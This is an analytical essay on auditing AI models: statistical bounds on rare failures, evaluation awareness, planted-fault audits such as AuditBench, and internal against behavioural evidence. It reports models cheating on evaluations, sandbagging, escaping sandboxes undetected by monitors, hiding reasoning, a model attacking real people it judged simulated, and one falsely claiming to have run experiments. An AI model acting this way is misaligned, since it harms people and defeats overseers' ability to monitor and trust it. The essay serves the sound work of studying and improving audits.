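An auditor who runs 3,000 tests without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. To rule out a rate above one failure in a million uses, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

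Targeted tests are much better than random samples at detecting rare failures. Suppose one CV in 500 mentions a career gap spent caring for someone, and the vendor of the CV-screening tool worries that a few of those CVs get absurd scores. A random sample of 3,000 CVs would contain about six with such a gap. If the vendor instead tested 3,000 CVs with such a gap and found no absurd scores, the upper bound on these failures would be 0.1% of those CVs, or two in a million of all CVs. But the vendor has to know which kind of CV to test, and the result doesn't cover any other kind.

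Developers' biggest audits also use targeted tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 describes about 4,100 investigations of each model it compared. Two AI investigators ran them from about 2,100 starting instructions, and both tried many of the same scenarios. If a failure never appeared in 4,100 independent investigations, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07%. But two attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, and if they always gave the same result, the bound would be about 0.14%. Either figure would apply only to scenarios like Anthropic's, many of which put the model under unusual pressure, and not to ordinary use.

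Some serious failures are so rare that an audit of that size could miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 of those would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the three.

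The fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. All of this evidence was behavioural. The first search missed the incident because its coverage was incomplete, and access to the models' activations would not have fixed that.

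A model could also misbehave so rarely that a test of fixed size would miss it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could act at a chosen low rate by asking it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without extra help in the prompt, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts, though following the instruction would have meant taking it about 40 times. This is reassuring, but the test shows only what the model does on request.

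### When a model treats a test as a test

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which the Code of Practice calls external validity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has found several reasons to doubt this assumption, including cheating by models. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a high score may not reflect a real skill.

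Evaluation awareness is a harder problem. It occurs when a model's written reasoning or activations represent the situation as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

In the worst case, a model would never fail while it considered the possibility that it was being tested. If it considered this in 96% of 3,000 tests, only the other 120 would show how it behaves when it does not. With no failures in those 120, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/120, or 2.5%. That allows up to 25,000 failures per million uses in which the model does not consider that it might be being tested, instead of up to 1,000.

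This is probably much too pessimistic for Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. A model that was equally suspicious in tests and in real use would also behave similarly in both. But AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, so an auditor can't assume that suspicion is harmless. AISI also warns that its behavioural tests cover a limited number of scenarios.

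Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. An auditor who had only interviewed the model would therefore have misjudged how it behaves.

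Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. But experts disagree about whether tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving yield meaningful evidence, according to *Loss of Oversight* (2026), an AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that drew on 25 interviews.

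Auditors usually look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but AISI's other December findings make this method less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out this way in ordinary use.

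In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so the share falls to about 16% if refusals count as failures to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complicated actions.

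In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

This should not worry the CV tool's vendor much, because nothing in a realistic altered CV marks it as a test. It matters most for audits that put a general-purpose model in an invented situation and watch what it does.

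### Can auditors find a fault that somebody planted?

To compare auditing methods, researchers train a fault into a model and let auditors look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, getting high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Invented documents in its training data described 52 supposed biases of those programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them.

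Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, prompt-based attacks, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, which contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. Because the experiment changed both kinds of access at once, with one model and only one team without them, it can't show which kind mattered.

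Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared methods more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep a secret, in one case a particular word, and measured how often an auditor could work it out. Auditors consistently did better with readings from the activations than with plain inputs and outputs alone, but the best behavioural methods were more successful. A model asked directly about its secret can refuse without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

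Cywiński and colleagues also found that the internal methods looked unrealistically good on one of their test models, because its training had biased its activations towards the secret. Any experiment with planted faults could have this problem, so results from a single test model deserve some suspicion.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used far more models in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and fake solutions to programming problems. They planted each behaviour by training models on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and they used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. These combinations gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

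The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any one of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
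| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of the last three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last row involves the model's internals. The study tested five tools that use internals, and they helped with some models but not others. When the training against confession was weaker, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. When that training was stronger, success fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

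Extra information can hurt because an auditor has limited time and can follow a false lead. Models with "more honest" activations often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted effort on those. Sometimes the agent failed to use a good lead. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

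Internal tools did help in some investigations. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

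Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

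The comparison isn't entirely fair to the internal tools. The behavioural tools were no better than plain chat until a helper model generated varied prompts for them, whereas three of the five internal tools read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in unusual conversations may leave no trace in those activations. The experiment also favoured internal tools in one way, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces in the activations that are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues expect faults that arise more diffusely to be harder to find.

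Neither approach worked well on the hardest models, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training not to confess. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### How much was the training data worth?

AuditBench is a better test of the value of internal access than the experiment with four teams, because its agent never had the training data. In AuditBench, giving the agent access to internals as well as chat improved its results by a few percentage points at most, averaged over the tools.

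Training data may well have been more useful, even here. On the models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs when the training against confession was weaker and in 82.6% when it was stronger. A model trained on documents tends to write similar ones when asked to continue a text. The invented Anthropic employees also reflected the training conversations. So the most successful behavioural tools worked partly by getting the model to reproduce its training data, which its developer could have searched directly.

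An outside auditor with limited bargaining power should therefore think carefully before asking for weights instead of data. For the CV tool, the recruiters' ratings might reveal a bias against carers sooner than the weights would. This advice is weaker for faults that no document describes, such as a habit a model learns because training rewards it.

Behavioural access can also be insufficient. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. If a model's wrong answers look like those of a weaker model, an auditor can learn very little from the answers alone. This doesn't show that examining the internals would have worked.

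### How developers use internals to check their tests

Developers now use mechanistic evidence mainly to check whether they can trust their behavioural evidence. Anthropic concedes in the Mythos 5.1 card that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessment by hiding its intentions or abilities. It therefore gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in words a model's activations at one point in a text. The investigator looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written.

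In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the model's activations in terms such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Someone who read only the transcript would have had much less reason to wonder whether the model would behave as well outside a test.

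Anthropic also found opposite cases, in which the model internally treated a situation as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. The investigator worked mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model, so these examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a figure for how often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes it from the card. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made:

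| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic's 43% is not comparable with AISI's 96%, because AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted cases in which that awareness seemed to shape a choice.

cheema's main complaint is that the card says almost nothing about how the choices changed, and that is the figure an assessor would most want. If awareness makes the model behave better, Anthropic's audit results are too good. If it makes the model careless, because nothing seems real, they are too bad. The Mythos 5.1 examples include both patterns, which may partly cancel out in an average. Anthropic does acknowledge the wider uncertainty: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations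 that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

The developer could get the missing figure by finding the activations that represent "this is a test", suppressing them, and running the same scenarios again. If misbehaviour rose from 1% to 4%, the original result depended on the model suspecting it was being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic taking this approach with an earlier Mythos model.

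Hua, Qin and colleagues showed in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) that suppressing evaluation awareness can work. They trained a model to write code differently when a cue suggested it was being tested, then altered its activations so that it behaved as it did in ordinary use, even with the cue present. The developer should also try random changes of the same size as a control, because suppression might cause the extra misbehaviour by damaging something else in the model.

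Anthropic does some checks without examining internals. To look for sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 on tests of dangerous capabilities, it had a model grade 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from hacking tests. None scored above 1 out of 10. If the grader reliably spotted sandbagging, the 3/*n* upper bounds on its rate would be 0.6% for the biology and chemistry tests and 1% for the hacking tests. That reliability is doubtful, because black-box access was insufficient in the sandbagging game.

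### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, makes the best-known case against relying on behavioural tests alone. Auditors who can only send prompts have little to guide their search for failures, whereas those with access to gradients can use them to find inputs that make the model fail. Access to the weights also lets auditors fine-tune a model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and trace a failure to its cause. The paper also calls for auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results, and argues that developers could protect their secrets through technical, physical and legal safeguards.

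Much of that argument holds even if mechanistic interpretability never becomes reliable. An auditor who uses gradients to find a bad input, or fine-tunes a model and tests it again, has used internal access to get better behavioural evidence. Once the auditor has found the input, anyone can see the failure. A developer therefore can't justify refusing access just by pointing out that circuit analysis is unreliable.

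Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current interpretability methods can't give high confidence that a model is not deceptive. He thought the same of behavioural methods, and wanted developers to use both as overlapping layers of defence.

AuditBench's success rates give a rough idea of how little a clean audit proves. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. The audit finds such faults 58% of the time, as the best tool did, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

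(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With the 22.2% average for the hardest models, the probability would fall only from 10% to about 8%. Running both kinds of audit would help if they missed different faults, but nobody has good figures for how often they miss the same ones.

Nanda seems right about certifying a model as safe, and Casper and colleagues seem right about what auditors should be able to see. These views are compatible because a method that can't rule out a fault may still find one.

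*Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, suggests a lower standard that internal evidence might meet. It argues that for most practical purposes nobody needs to show that an observation, such as written reasoning or a set of activations, is faithful, as long as it lets a monitor identify something important, for example that an action will cause harm. This is a good standard for flagging problems, but it is too low for the letter to a rejected applicant, who is owed an account of the procedure the firm actually applied.

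### Repeatability, coverage, cost and ease of checking

An assessor who has to choose between the two kinds of evidence faces roughly these trade-offs:

| | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Anyone with the prompts and the same model version can rerun a test, though answers may vary | The activations for a fixed input barely vary, but what analysts conclude from them can |
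| Coverage | Enormous numbers of transcripts, but only situations that somebody tried or recorded | Can reveal a problem behind good behaviour, but only one that the tool can read |
| Cost | Low per test, high for rare failures | High at first, because the tools have to suit the particular model |
| Ease of checking | A reader can often judge the transcript directly | Usually takes a further experiment and a specialist |

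Behavioural evidence is easier to repeat than mechanistic evidence only while the developer keeps the tested version available. A vendor that reaches a model over the internet may be unable to rerun last year's tests. Mechanistic evidence has a different weakness, the disagreement between analysts that Mahale measured.

Internal tools require engineering work and access as well as computing. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their sparse autoencoders and activation oracles too long and noisy for the agent to use, and had to build several stages of filtering. They could use autoencoders already released for Llama 3.3 70B, but the developer of a new proprietary model would have to train its own, and an outside auditor would have to persuade the developer to share them. Once the tools exist, applying them to a few hundred suspicious transcripts takes much less computing than running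 millions more tests.

Evidence from behaviour and evidence from internals are often easiest to check together. In AuditBench's successful cases, a sparse autoencoder or an odd invented user gave the agent a hypothesis, which it confirmed by prompting the model. An assessor who doubted the autoencoder could ignore it and repeat the prompts. The vendor could likewise use a finding about its scoring network to choose which CVs to alter.

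Some findings from a model's internals can't be checked against the transcript. In a coding session described in the Mythos 5.1 card, the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and reported that one of them won decisively "in my runs". It had no means of running code, so the transcript is enough to show that the statement was false. Anthropic's tool described the model's activations as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If that is accurate, the model represented its own claim as an invention, which is a more serious fault than a mistake. But the tool is a neural network that writes plausible text, and an assessor can't confirm its description by rereading the transcript.
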